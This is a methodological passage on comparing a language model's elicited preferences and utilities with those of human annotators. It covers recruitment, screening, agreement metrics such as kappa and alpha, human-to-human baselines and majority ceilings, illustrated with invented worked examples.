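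In the study, trained experts judged paintings using a detailed scoring guide. The advantage for pairs may not hold when ordinary people choose between outcomes such as a carbon tax and a horse. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no such advantage when 33 computer science students judged 720 pairs of chatbot replies in both formats. Two students gave the same answer 59% of the time when they compared replies directly and 54% when the researchers inferred the preference from ratings, but agreement beyond chance was almost identical.

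More importantly, the same student's direct choice and inferred choice matched only 60% of the time, and few of the items that divided students in one format also divided them in the other. Hung found that format strongly affected models' preferences too. So even if ratings were as reliable as pairs, comparing people's ratings with a model's forced choices would mix differences in format with differences in preferences. Annotators should compare pairs because the model did. Ratings are a useful addition when the researcher wants to know how much people care, which is one reason Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) chose them in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*.

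### Recruiting the annotators

At least two people must judge each pair to provide a human-to-human baseline. The studies above used between two and five people per pair, which is enough to estimate average agreement over many pairs but leaves the majority view on any single pair uncertain. Collecting more answers per pair also makes the ranking more stable. In *UtilityBench*, agreement between the human and model rankings rose as the researchers pooled more judgements from either the humans or the model.

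The annotators also have to represent the people named in the claim, which is difficult even with careful recruitment. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to hold conversations with 21 language models and rate their replies. They recruited through Prolific, which offered samples matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender only for Britain and the United States, and only for groups of at least 300. For other countries they ran 33 separate studies with quotas, so that the platform's most active countries would not dominate. Even so, the matched samples differed somewhat from recent census figures, and the participants as a whole all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

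The models' rankings changed with the composition of the panel. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, one of Meta's Llama models ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Random groups of 100 participants produced noisy rankings. Some of the regional differences could arise because people in different places talked about different things, but Kirk and colleagues also found people who asked nearly identical questions and disagreed about the answers.

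Opinions about lives, taxes and the rights of AI systems could easily vary more than these judgements of chatbot replies. A claim about "human values" therefore needs far more than a census-matched sample of one country, and a panel of 40 graduate students can support only a claim about graduate students. Recording each annotator's background at least lets the researcher check whether agreement with the model is higher in some groups than in others.

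### Screening without removing dissent

Some paid annotators click at random, which pulls both the agreement rate and the baseline towards 50%. It is hard to exclude these annotators without also excluding careful people who have unusual preferences.

Lyu and colleagues accepted only native English speakers with a university degree and an approval rating above 99% on earlier tasks. They gave fifty of these people a test of ten pairs of chatbot replies, in which one reply was clearly better, and required nine correct answers to pass. The final group had 16 members. This test works for chatbot replies because a reply can be plainly wrong. If the pairs were outcomes, the "correct" answer would be the researcher's or the majority's preference, and the test would select people who share it.

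Screening out annotators can change agreement rates even if nobody changes their mind. In an invented example, seven of ten annotators prefer the kayak and three prefer the horse. Of the 45 possible pairs of annotators, 24 agree, so the human-to-human baseline is 53%. If screening removes two of the people who prefer the horse, the baseline rises to 75%. Agreement with a model that prefers the kayak rises from 70% to 88%, and agreement with one that prefers the horse falls from 30% to 13%.

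A fair attention check has a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's values, such as an instruction to choose Option B on a particular question. *STATe-of-Thoughts* analysed only people who passed both of its attention checks. Zhao and colleagues made their experts look at each pair for at least ten seconds before answering, and repeated 30 pairs per expert later in the session. The experts gave the same answer between 78.3% and 93.3% of the time. Inconsistent answers to repeated pairs can expose someone who is clicking at random, but they shouldn't be grounds for exclusion on their own, since a careful person who is nearly indifferent will also change their answer. Zhao and colleagues also reviewed the experts who were furthest from the consensus and excluded none of them, which was wise, because a baseline should capture how far people are from the consensus.

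Dropping contested pairs inflates the baseline, just as dropping annotators does. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the 13% of items on which two annotators disagreed most strongly, agreement beyond chance rose from 0.40 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Removing such items may be reasonable for training data, where the aim is a clean label, but in a comparison of preferences it deletes evidence that people disagree.

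Annotators should also work alone. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), three people labelled 299 items and then discussed their disagreements. Their final labels agreed 93.71% of the time, but as the paper notes, this figure doesn't measure independent agreement. It is therefore an unfair baseline for a model that took no part in the discussion.

### A specification for 300 pairs

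The following design would test whether a model's values resemble those of adults living in the United States.

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Random pairs | 210 pairs, with 70 from each third of all possible pairs when ordered by utility gap |
| Value pairs | 60 pairs about lives in different countries, or about the interests of people and AI systems |
| Control pairs | 30 pairs on which almost everyone should agree |
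| Wording | Outcomes in the third person, then "Exactly one of these events will happen, and everything else stays as it is. Which would be better?" |
| Background facts | The same for people and the model, wherever the answer depends on them |
| Format | A forced choice, then "much better", "a little better" or "no real difference" |
| Annotators | 300 people matched to the census, each judging 14 random pairs, 4 value pairs and 2 control pairs |
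| Answers per pair | 20 from people and 20 from the model, with ten in each order |
| Checks | Two questions with an instructed answer and three repeated pairs per annotator |
| Exclusions | Only people who fail an instructed question, replaced by others of similar age, ethnicity and gender |
| Near-even model choices | Pairs on which the model picks x 6 to 14 times, reported separately |

The researcher would first rerun the elicitation with the new wording and keep all 300 pairs out of the fit. The three bands of random pairs are equal in size, so a plain average over those 210 pairs estimates agreement on a typical pair. The researcher would report separate agreement rates for the value pairs and the control pairs, and should fix the exclusion rule and the range for near-even choices before anyone sees the answers.

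Each annotator would answer 25 main questions. At 25 seconds per question, roughly the pace of Zhao and colleagues' experts, this would take each annotator a little over ten minutes and the whole panel about 52 hours. At the $16 an hour that Lyu and colleagues paid, the panel would cost around $830, excluding platform fees and pay for the time spent on the strength questions.

Twenty pairs are too few to fit a utility function to each person. A researcher who wants that control could ask a smaller group to judge all 190 pairs among 20 of the outcomes, which would take each person about 80 minutes at the same pace.

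## Computing agreement between the model and the annotators

A study with this design produces about 20 answers from people and 20 from the model on each of 300 pairs. Researchers summarise such data in several ways that can give quite different impressions of the same answers. Before choosing a method, they have to decide what counts as the model's choice.

### Direct choices or fitted utilities

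The model's direct choice on a pair is the outcome it picked in most of its answers. Its fitted choice is the outcome with the higher elicited utility. The two usually match, but GPT-4o's held-out accuracy in *Utility Engineering* was 92.0%, so they differed on about 8% of the held-out pairs.

Some of these differences are errors in the fit. A single ranking can't reproduce a cycle, and the fit may misplace an outcome that appeared in few comparisons. In other cases the model showed almost no preference, as when GPT-4o's answers split evenly between $3,000 and a car. The fit also uses each outcome's comparisons with all the others, and it will almost always put one mean slightly above the other, so the fitted utilities indicate a preference that the model's direct answers didn't show.

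Switching from direct to fitted choices lowers the overall agreement rate by f(2a − 1), where f is the share of pairs on which the two choices differ and a is the rate at which people match the direct choice on those pairs. This is because anyone who doesn't match one choice must match the other. If f is 8% and people split 55 to 45 in favour of the direct choice, the rate falls by 0.8 points. If f is still 8% but the fitted choices on those pairs are errors as plain as ranking $600,000 above $800,000, and 98% of people match the direct choice, the rate falls by 7.7 points.

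A claim about how GPT-4o trades lives in one country against lives in another depends on the fitted utilities, so the annotators' judgements should be compared with the fitted choices. For a claim about how the model answers questions, the direct choices are better. Computing both agreement rates on the same pairs takes little extra work. If people agree with the direct choices much more often than with the fitted ones, the fit is probably the cause of the difference.

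An even split in the direct answers can count as half a match. The pair then contributes 50% whatever people chose, which pulls the overall rate towards 50%. A model that matches people 75% of the time on 90% of the pairs and is evenly split on the other 10% scores 72.5%.

### Matching individuals and matching the majority

The following invented results, for four pairs with 20 answers on each side, will serve for several measures.

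| Pair | People choosing the first outcome | Model answers choosing the first outcome | People matching the model's usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global poverty falls 10% / asteroid devastates the Earth | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Kayak / horse | 14 | 16 | 14 |
| New species discovered / athlete sets a record | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| Carbon tax / 2% rise in interest rates | 13 | 19 | 13 |

For pair i, let q(i) be the share of people who chose the first outcome and p(i) the share of the model's answers that did. The agreement on that pair, a(i), is q(i) if the model usually chose the first outcome and 1 − q(i) if it usually chose the second. Over n pairs, the agreement rate with individual annotators is

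A = [a(1) + a(2) + … + a(n)] / n.

The average agreement across the four pairs is (1.00 + 0.70 + 0.45 + 0.65) / 4, or 70%. Counting matches across all judgements gives the same figure, 56 out of 80, because every pair has 20 annotators. If the number of annotators varied, this count would give more weight to pairs with more annotators, whereas averaging over pairs weights them all equally.

Taking the model's usual choice removes the randomness in its answers, but each person answers only once. The researcher can instead compare one random answer from the model with one random person's answer. These match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which averages 68% over the four pairs. This measure is fairer if the researcher plans to compare the result with how often two people agree.

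This measure can't reach 100% when people disagree. A respondent who sided with the majority on all four pairs would score only 72.5%, so the model's 70% is close to the best possible score, but readers can't tell that from the 70% alone.

Agreement with the majority vote avoids this limit. It is the share of pairs on which the model's usual choice matches the annotators' more popular choice, which in the example is three out of four, or 75%. But this measure counts a narrow majority as much as a unanimous one. If two annotators had switched from the athlete's record to the new species, majority agreement would have risen from 75% to 100%, while agreement with individuals would have risen only from 70% to 72.5%. Narrow majorities are also unreliable. If 60% of the population prefers the kayak to the horse, a random panel of 20 will favour the horse 13% of the time and tie 12% of the time.

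A model's rate of agreement with the majority is not directly comparable to the rate at which two people agree. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the language model matched the majority's view of which argument was more persuasive 72.0% of the time, while two people agreed 56.0% of the time. Much of this gap could come from the difference between the two measures. If people split 67 to 33 on every pair, two of them would agree 56% of the time, but one person would match the majority of a large panel 67% of the time. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ratings of chatbot answers, where a model agreed with the average of three annotators better than the annotators agreed with each other. The paper attributes this to averaging, which reduces the noise in individual ratings.

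*Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single figure for agreement with the majority can hide where a model differs from people. The study used a dataset in which five people had judged whether one sentence follows from another, and had Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet judge the same items. Where at most three of the five people agreed, 60% of their labels matched the majority and the model matched it 61% of the time, so the model looked much like another person. Where all five agreed, the model matched them only 89% of the time. Choices between outcomes have a right answer less often than these items do, but majority agreement is still most informative when researchers report it separately for clear and narrow majorities.

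### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Two respondents who ignore the question will still agree on some pairs by luck. Cohen's kappa rescales the agreement rate A so that 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

kappa = (A − E) / (1 − E).

The expected agreement E depends on how often each respondent gives each answer. If the model chooses the first outcome in a share u of pairs and people choose it in a share v, then E = uv + (1 − u)(1 − v).

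Suppose the researcher decides at random which outcome of each pair to call the first, and shows both orders equally often. The model will then choose the first outcome about half the time, whatever its preferences, so u is 0.5. E is therefore 0.5v + 0.5(1 − v), which is 0.5 for any v, and

kappa = (A − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2A − 1.

When binary choices are evenly split, kappa equals the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate, so 70% agreement gives a kappa of 0.40. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* randomised the order of the conversations and found that the model agreed with people 76.3% of the time after ties were removed. That should give a kappa of 0.526, and the paper reports 0.525. The same rule gives the correlation between evenly split binary choices. Abdel Haq and colleagues report a correlation of 0.22 between two people's choices of life story, which matches 61%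 agreement and 39% disagreement.

For randomised forced choices, kappa adds no information to the agreement rate. It is mainly useful for comparing studies with different numbers of options. When ties are included as a third answer, the 59.0% agreement in the conversation study corresponds to a kappa of 0.337. The formula for two options would give 0.18 because it assumes chance agreement of 50%, but the third answer lowers chance agreement to about 38%.

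Kappa is misleading when nearly all answers fall into one category. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether chatbots set aside a user's stored preferences when appropriate. Two annotators checked a sample of 200 pairs of situations by answering four yes-or-no questions.

| Question | Judgements | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the preference apply in this situation? | 400 | 99.25% | about 50% | 0.985 |
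| Is the pair properly controlled? | 200 | 99.50% | 99.50% | 0 |
| Is the request natural and answerable? | 400 | 97.75% | 97.77% | −0.010 |
| Is the preference still valid? | 400 | 100% | 100% | undefined |

On the second question, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. Chance agreement is 1 × 0.995 + 0 × 0.005, or 99.5%, which equals their observed agreement, so kappa is 0. On the first question they agreed slightly less often, but about half the answers were "yes", so chance agreement was lower and kappa was almost perfect. When both annotators gave the same answer every time, the formula became zero divided by zero. Lu and colleagues point out that agreement on the dominant answer doesn't show that the annotators would agree about the exceptions. A kappa of 0 doesn't show that they would disagree either, since the sample contained only one exception.

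Careless data entry can make kappa misleadingly low. If a researcher always lists the model's preferred outcome first, the model's answer is "first" on every pair. Expected agreement then equals observed agreement, so kappa is 0 even if 95% of people side with the model. Shuffling which outcome is labelled "first" in each pair before the calculation raises kappa to 0.90.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of respondents and allows for missing answers, which suits a study in which each annotator sees only 20 of the 300 pairs. It is

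alpha = 1 − D(o) / D(e),

where D(o) is the observed rate of disagreement between two answers to the same item, and D(e) is the rate expected if the two answers came at random from all items together. With two options used equally often and a large sample, D(e) is about 0.5, so alpha is also about 2A − 1.

Skewed answers affect alpha in the same way. Elangovan and colleagues examined 26 comparisons of two chatbots in which the human raters were unanimous and almost always preferred the same chatbot. Claude 3 Sonnet chose that chatbot every time and matched people on 92% of the items, yet alpha was −0.02. When the main interest is which option wins, as it is here, they recommend Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance would spread answers evenly over the options. With two options, Randolph's kappa is always 2A − 1, however the researcher orders the options.

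Alpha also treats respondents as interchangeable, so computing it with the model added as a 21st annotator gives a weak measure of the model's agreement with people. Only 20 of the 210 pairings of respondents would include the model. If the 20 people split 16 to 4 on every comparison, their alpha is about 0.33. Adding a model that always sides with the majority raises it to 0.35, and adding one that always sides with the minority lowers it to 0.24.

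Averaging the alphas between the model and each person isolates the model's agreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) does this for 20 texts from each of 14 papers. The average alpha was 0.329 between language models and the human coders, and 0.199 between crowd workers and the same coders. The comparison is fair because both figures measure agreement with individual people.

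Chance correction doesn't remove the advantage of comparing the model with a majority. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people compared each of 400 pairs of dialogues about dementia care. Their agreement with each other was 0.52, measured by Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for several raters. The model's agreement with their majority was 0.64, measured by Cohen's kappa. Comparing the model with one person at a time would probably have given a lower figure than 0.64.

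### Comparing probabilities with human shares

All of these measures discard information about how evenly the model's answers were divided. A probabilistic score keeps it by comparing p(i) with q(i) directly. The simplest is the mean squared difference:

S = average of (p(i) − q(i))².

A score of 0 means the model's share matches the human share on every pair. For the four pairs, the squared differences are 0, 0.01, 0.2025 and 0.09, which average about 0.076. Random answering, with p = 0.5 on every pair, would score 0.079 on the same data. Although the model's agreement rate is 70%, its probabilistic score is barely better than that of random answering, because the model is nearly certain about two pairs on which people are divided.

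Correlating p with q over the pairs would not reveal this overconfidence, because stretching every probability away from 0.5 by the same factor leaves the correlation unchanged. *STATe-of-Thoughts* used this kind of measure and found a correlation of 0.493 between the model's choices and the share of people preferring an argument.

A common alternative is cross-entropy, −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)], averaged over pairs. Mazeika and colleagues used it to train a small model towards the vote shares of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which six citizens voted on each question. They then measured success by agreement with the assembly's majority, which ignores the shares. Cross-entropy is awkward for evaluation because it is infinite if the model picks the kayak in all 20 answers and even one person prefers the horse. Adding half an answer to each option before computing the share makes p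 about 0.98 and keeps the score finite, a correction that the squared difference doesn't need.

Comparing overall distributions requires fewer answers per pair than comparing pair by pair. Elangovan and colleagues group items by the most common human answer, then use the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure the distance between all the human answers and all the model's answers in each group. They acknowledge that this can hide disagreements about particular items. When the outcomes in each pair are randomly ordered, "first" and "second" don't refer to anything consistent across pairs, so groups based on those answers wouldn't mean much. With 20 answers per pair from both the humans and the model, comparing pair by pair is better.

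Probabilistic scores suit a model used to simulate a survey, because it should reproduce the share of people who choose each option. But they are a poor main measure for a study of values. If 70% of people choose a kayak over another option, a model that always picks the kayak isn't obviously worse than one that picks it 70% of the time.

### Correlating human and model utilities

The researcher can also fit the same Thurstonian model to people's choices and correlate the resulting mean utilities with the language model's. A Pearson correlation doesn't depend on the arbitrary zero and unit of either scale. It is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. Mazeika and colleagues used this measure to compare utilities from different versions of their prompt and from politicians simulated by a language model. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders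 and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13.

Fitting utilities to people's choices requires comparing each outcome several times. With 300 pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, each outcome would appear in 1.2 pairs on average, which is far too few. With 50 outcomes, the average would be 12.

One extreme outcome can dominate the correlation. Suppose the human and model utilities of 19 outcomes are uncorrelated, each set with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the twentieth outcome, the asteroid, has a utility of −10 in both sets. The correlation over all 20 outcomes would be about 0.83. Nearly everyone rejects the asteroid in every pair, so the choices barely determine how far below the others it belongs. Using a rank correlation reduces the asteroid's influence, and repeating the calculation without extreme outcomes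 also helps.

Sampling error has the opposite effect. A small panel produces noisy human utilities, which correlate less with anything else. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected r = observed r / √(human reliability × model reliability).

The reliability of a set of utilities is its expected correlation with a second set estimated in the same way from fresh data. For people, the researcher can split the annotators into two random halves, fit utilities to each half, and compute the correlation r between them. Each half has only half the data, so the full panel's reliability is higher, at about 2r / (1 + r), or 0.70 when r is 0.54. For the model, the researcher can repeat the elicitation. If the model's reliability is 0.98 and its observed correlation with people is 0.60, the correlation corrected for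 unreliability is 0.60 / √(0.70 × 0.98), or 0.72.

The corrected value estimates how well the model's utilities would correlate with those of a very large panel, not with those of a typical person. It is also sensitive to the estimate of human reliability. If that were 0.35, the same observed correlation would give a corrected value of 1.02, which is impossible. A report should therefore give the uncorrected figure as well. The model's reliability of 0.98 covers only repeated answers to the same prompt, and Hung's results suggest that a different question format could change the model's ranking far more.

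Agreement rates and correlations of utilities can rank models differently. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated how people and GPT-5.4 valued 28 template life stories, measured in units of income. Reasoning before choosing slightly raised the correlation between GPT-5.4's choices and individual people's, from 0.33 to 0.36, but it lowered the share of variance in the model's valuations explained by human valuations from 84% to 58%. They note that if a fifth of respondents answered at random, every coefficient in the choice model would shrink by a fifth, while the ratio of any two would stay the same. This makes valuations in units of income easier to compare across respondents who differ in how noisily they answer.

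### What pooling people's answers assumes

Fitting one utility function to everyone's choices treats the annotators as a single respondent whose answers vary. Each outcome has one mean, and differences between people become noise around it. If half the annotators strongly favor a carbon tax and half strongly oppose it, the pooled mean falls in between, and a model that is indifferent to the tax appears to agree with the annotators even though none of them is indifferent. The Thurstonian model also assumes that the noise is independent across outcomes, but people who dislike a carbon tax probably dislike other environmental regulations too.

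In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) examine the assumptions behind a related practice, averaging people's ratings of machine-written text. Giving everyone the same scale from 0 to 100 isn't enough to justify averaging, because one person may use only 0 to 10 and another only 90 to 100. Drawing on earlier work by Craig Boutilier, they show that averaging is justified if all annotators also agree on the best and worst outcomes and give those two the same scores. People might agree that the asteroid is the worst outcome on Mazeika and colleagues' list, but they are much less likely to agree on whether the best is $500,000, a job running Google's technology or a fall in global poverty.

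Forced choices avoid the problem of different scales, but they don't record how strong a preference is. Everyone prefers $11 to $10, so this pair pushes the two fitted means far apart, even though hardly anyone cares about the extra dollar. The pooled utilities measure how consistently people choose an outcome, which is only loosely related to how much they want it.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that probabilities of preference are easier to average than ratings, because 0.7 means the same thing for every annotator. Averaging them requires assuming only that people's stated probabilities are right on average and that 0.5 means indifference. When 90 crowd workers compared four versions of GPT-3 and human writers as storytellers, averaged probabilities recovered all five expected results, while averaged ratings recovered two.

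The share of annotators who choose the kayak is an average of this kind, with each person counted as 0 or 1. The rate of agreement with individual annotators therefore needs weaker assumptions than a correlation with pooled utilities, so it is the better headline figure. The correlation is still useful for claims about the size of trade-offs. If the annotators fall into recognisable groups, such as supporters and opponents of a carbon tax, fitting utilities to each group separately shows which group's utilities are closest to the model's.

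## Setting the human-to-human baseline and the ceiling

In the invented example of four pairs, the model matched individual annotators 70% of the time. To judge that score, we need to know how often the annotators match one another and the highest score any respondent could reach with them. We can calculate both from how people split on each pair.

### Why a model can beat the baseline

Suppose a share p of people prefer outcome x to outcome y. Two people chosen at random both pick x with probability p² and both pick y with probability (1 − p)². The human-to-human baseline for the pair is therefore

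B = p² + (1 − p)².

A respondent who always picks the more popular outcome matches a random person with probability

C = max(p, 1 − p).

This is the majority ceiling, and no respondent can beat it. Suppose a share p of people pick x, and a respondent picks x with probability s. The respondent matches a random person with probability sp + (1 − s)(1 − p), which rises with s when p is above one half and falls with s when p is below it. The best s is therefore 1 or 0, unless people are evenly split, in which case every s does equally well.

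If m is the majority's share, the gap between the ceiling and the baseline is

C − B = m − m² − (1 − m)² = (1 − m)(2m − 1).

The gap is never negative, because m lies between one half and 1. It is zero when people are unanimous or evenly split, and largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when they split 75 to 25. At that split, two people agree 62.5% of the time, while a respondent who sides with the majority agrees with a person 75% of the time.

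A model can therefore beat the baseline by being less variable than people. When s equals p, the matching probability becomes p² + (1 − p)², so a model that simulated a random person perfectly would only equal the baseline. The annotators were also reporting their own preferences, not trying to match anyone else's, so a model that scores higher hasn't beaten them at a task they were attempting.

Language models often give nearly the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Elangovan and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet label each item 20 times, with settings chosen to make its answers vary. On one dataset, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.96 among the model's own labels and 0.70 among labels from different people. The two figures measure different things, since the first is one respondent's consistency and the second is agreement among many, but the 0.96 shows that randomness in the model's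 answers would hardly lower its score.

Many researchers nevertheless treat agreement between annotators as an upper limit on what a model can achieve. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) cites an earlier review that found 20 systems above this limit, and uses simulations to explain how that happens. In the simplest simulation, two annotators label items as positive or negative, with probabilities that depend on a single feature. Each labels half of the 1,000 training items, and a logistic regression learns from all of them. On new items, the regression's kappa with the annotators averaged about 0.35, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.16. Since the two labels were about equally common, these values correspond to agreement rates of roughly 67.5% and 58%.

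The regression's lead over the baseline grew when the annotators also had different thresholds for calling an item positive, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each of them than they were to each other. But when Richie and colleagues hid from the regression a second feature that influenced the annotators, it lost some of its lead and in some settings fell below the baseline. Consistency helps a model only if it predicts the more popular answer moderately well. On pairs that people split m to 1 − m, a model equals the baseline if it picks the popular side on a share m of them, so on pairs that split 65 to 35, it needs to pick the majority side only 65% of the time.

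### Two models and one baseline

Suppose a study has four equally large groups of outcome pairs. People split 95/5 on each pair in the first group, 80/20 in the second, 65/35 in the third and 50/50 in the fourth. Model A sides with the majority whenever there is one. Model B does the same except in the 65/35 group, where it sides with the minority on every pair.

| Support for the more popular outcome | Human-to-human baseline | Model A (the ceiling) | Model B |
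|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 95% | 95% |
| 80% | 68.0% | 80% | 80% |
| 65% | 54.5% | 65% | 35% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50% | 50% |
| Average | 65.75% | 72.5% | 65.0% |

On average, Model B agrees with people almost exactly as often as another person does, yet it rejects the popular view on a quarter of all pairs. If the 65% group held all the pairs about lives in different countries, someone who looked only at the average would miss the disagreement that was most important for the study to find. It is visible when that group has its own baseline, because Model B agrees with people on 35% of those comparisons, while two people agree on 54.5%.

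The ceiling in this example is 6.75 points above the baseline, so a model can lose that much by going against majorities before it drops below the baseline. Going against the majority on a pair lowers expected agreement on that pair by 2m − 1, which is 30 points if the pair splits 65 to 35 and 90 points if it splits 95 to 5. A model could therefore reject a nearly unanimous preference on 30% of the pairs that split 95 to 5 (7.5% of all pairs), side with the majority everywhere else, and still score exactly the baseline of 65.75%.

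Reaching the baseline is therefore weak evidence that a model shares people's values. The distance to the ceiling is more informative, and here it is zero for Model A and 7.5 points for Model B.

### Estimating the baseline from a panel

In practice the researcher doesn't know p, only that k of n annotators chose x. It is tempting to put k/n in place of p in the formula for the baseline. But that counts each annotator as agreeing with themselves, which raises the result. The correct estimator uses only pairings of different people:

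b = [k(k − 1) + (n − k)(n − k − 1)] / [n(n − 1)].

Of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different annotators, k(k − 1) both chose x and (n − k)(n − k − 1) both chose y. If 14 of 20 annotators chose the kayak over the horse, the estimate is (14 × 13 + 6 × 5) / (20 × 19), or 55.8%, while the shortcut of putting 0.7 into the formula gives 58%. The error is much larger in a small panel. With three annotators from an evenly split population, the shortcut gives an average of 66.7%, compared with 50% for the correct estimator.

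For the four pairs on which the model scored 70%, the annotators had split 20 to 0, 14 to 6, 9 to 11 and 13 to 7. The estimated baselines for these pairs are 100%, 55.8%, 47.9% and 52.1%. They average 64.0%, so the model is six points above the baseline. The third estimate is below 50%, although the true baseline for a pair can't be. Raising such estimates to 50% would bias the average upwards.

Two annotators per pair are enough for an unbiased baseline. Each pair then contributes either 0% or 100% agreement, and the average over a few hundred pairs is still informative. A pair with only one answer can't be used to measure agreement between people, so both the baseline and the model's rate should exclude it. The two averages should also give each pair the same weight.

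A baseline applies only to the population and question it was measured on. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, clearer coding rules raised agreement among the human coders and between the coders and the language models. Describing the starting situation more clearly could also raise agreement on choices between outcomes. A researcher who rewrites the question therefore needs a new baseline, and one from a different study is at best a rough guide.

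### Small panels inflate the ceiling

The obvious estimate of the ceiling on a pair is too high on average. It is the share of annotators who chose the panel's more popular outcome, or max(k, n − k)/n when k of n annotators chose the first outcome. Suppose three annotators judge a pair on which the population is evenly split. They are unanimous a quarter of the time, which gives an estimate of 100%, and they split two to one the rest of the time, which gives 66.7%. The average estimate is 75%, although the true ceiling is 50%. The bias shrinks slowly as the panel grows.

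| Annotators per pair | Expected estimate on an evenly split pair | Expected estimate over the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.0% | 82.9% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 79.3% |
| 20 | 58.8% | 74.9% |
| True ceiling | 50.0% | 72.5% |

In a study with three annotators per pair, Model A would appear to be ten points below the ceiling, even though no respondent could do better. The ceiling is inflated because each panel's majority depends partly on which annotators happened to be chosen. No fixed set of answers could match more of those annotators' judgements than the ceiling indicates, but answers that reached it would match fewer judgements from new annotators.

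*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows how much this can matter in real data. It estimates the lowest error rate any program could achieve when labelling the emotion in a short text, if a random annotator's label counts as correct. For each text, that minimum is 1 minus the share of people who choose the most popular label. The dataset averaged only 3.41 annotators per text. With seven emotion classes, the estimated minimum error was 25.8% by one statistical method and 39.1% by another.

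The share of an existing program's errors that no program could have avoided was even less certain, ranging from 38% to an impossible 103% depending on the method. Inoshita accepts only that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable, which holds under the most cautious assumptions. The same problem arises with Model B, which fails to match people on 35% of judgements. With the true ceiling, 27.5 of those 35 percentage points are unavoidable, but with the ceiling estimated from three annotators, only about 17 would appear to be.

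One remedy is to use different annotators to determine the majority and to test agreement with it. Inoshita splits each item's annotators into two groups, estimates the most popular label from one group and checks it against the other. This removes the effect of luck, but a small group sometimes picks the less popular side by mistake, so the result tends to be too low. Leaving out one annotator at a time wastes less data. The researcher finds the most popular outcome among the other n − 1 annotators, checks whether the one left out chose it, and repeats this for each annotator.

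With 20 annotators per pair, this method gives an expected 71.8% over the four groups, and the simple share gives 74.9%. The true ceiling of 72.5% lies between them, and the range is narrow enough for most purposes. With three annotators per pair, the expected values are 65.75% and 82.9%, a range too wide to be useful. Reporting a ceiling therefore requires far more annotators per pair than reporting only a baseline.

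If a model seems to score well above the ceiling, researchers should look for mistakes. Inoshita treats such a result as a sign that the ceiling was badly estimated, test answers leaked or the scoring rules didn't match, rather than as evidence of superhuman performance.

### One other person, or the rest of the panel

The one-to-one baseline B compares each person with one other person. Some studies instead use a leave-one-out baseline, which compares each person with the majority of the remaining annotators. Lyu and colleagues used this baseline for the chatbot replies in *HREF*, comparing each of the four annotators with the other three. Annotators could call a tie, so the other three could all give different answers, in which case the researchers chose one at random.

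Lyu and colleagues then scored their automatic judges against the same sets of three annotators, so the human and machine figures are comparable. People scored 67.0%, and a combination of automatic methods scored 69.4%. Part of that lead is probably luck, because they chose the best method for each of 11 kinds of task using the same human judgements that produced the score. The best single method, a Llama model given a human-written reply, scored 67.9%.

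A leave-one-out baseline is usually higher than a one-to-one baseline, because a majority of three is more predictable than one person. It isn't inherently fairer or stricter, but the model needs to be scored against the same reference as the people. In the four groups, changing the reference changes the scores even though everyone's preferences stay the same.

| Reference | A person | Model A | Model B |
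|---|---|---|---|
| One other person | 65.75% | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| Majority of three other people | 68.7% | 77.7% | 66.8% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 72.5% | 87.5% | 62.5% |

Model B scores below a person in every row. But if a researcher compared Model B's agreement with majorities of three (66.8%) to people's agreement with one another (65.75%), Model B would seem to do better than a person.

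The opposite mistake is to compare each person with a majority that includes their own answer. With three annotators per pair, people would match such a majority 82.9% of the time. Model A gives the best possible answers, but because they aren't counted in the majority, it would match only 77.7% of the time and would seem to do worse than people.

A similar problem affects a comparison by Elangovan and colleagues. On a dataset with five human labels per item, 88% of the human labels matched the majority of the five, and Claude 3 Sonnet matched it 82% of the time. Each human label had helped to form that majority, which inflates the human figure. Their Randolph's kappa of 0.70 implies that two people agreed only about 80% of the time. The model looks six points worse than people by the first human figure and two points better by the second, but neither comparison is like for like. A leave-one-out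 figure for people would lie between the two human figures.

Sorting pairs by how the annotators split creates a related problem. If five annotators are unanimous, their agreement on that pair is 100% by construction, but in the four groups a sixth person would match them only 86% of the time. So when Elangovan and colleagues find that the model matches 89% of unanimous items, part of its shortfall from 100% would probably appear for a new person too. If two annotators disagree, their agreement is 0%, but any answer matches one of them, so even random answers seem to beat people. Elangovan and colleagues demonstrate this second effect with a program that labels at random. A researcher who wants separate baselines for clear and contested pairs can avoid both effects by sorting the pairs with half of the annotators and measuring agreement with the other half.

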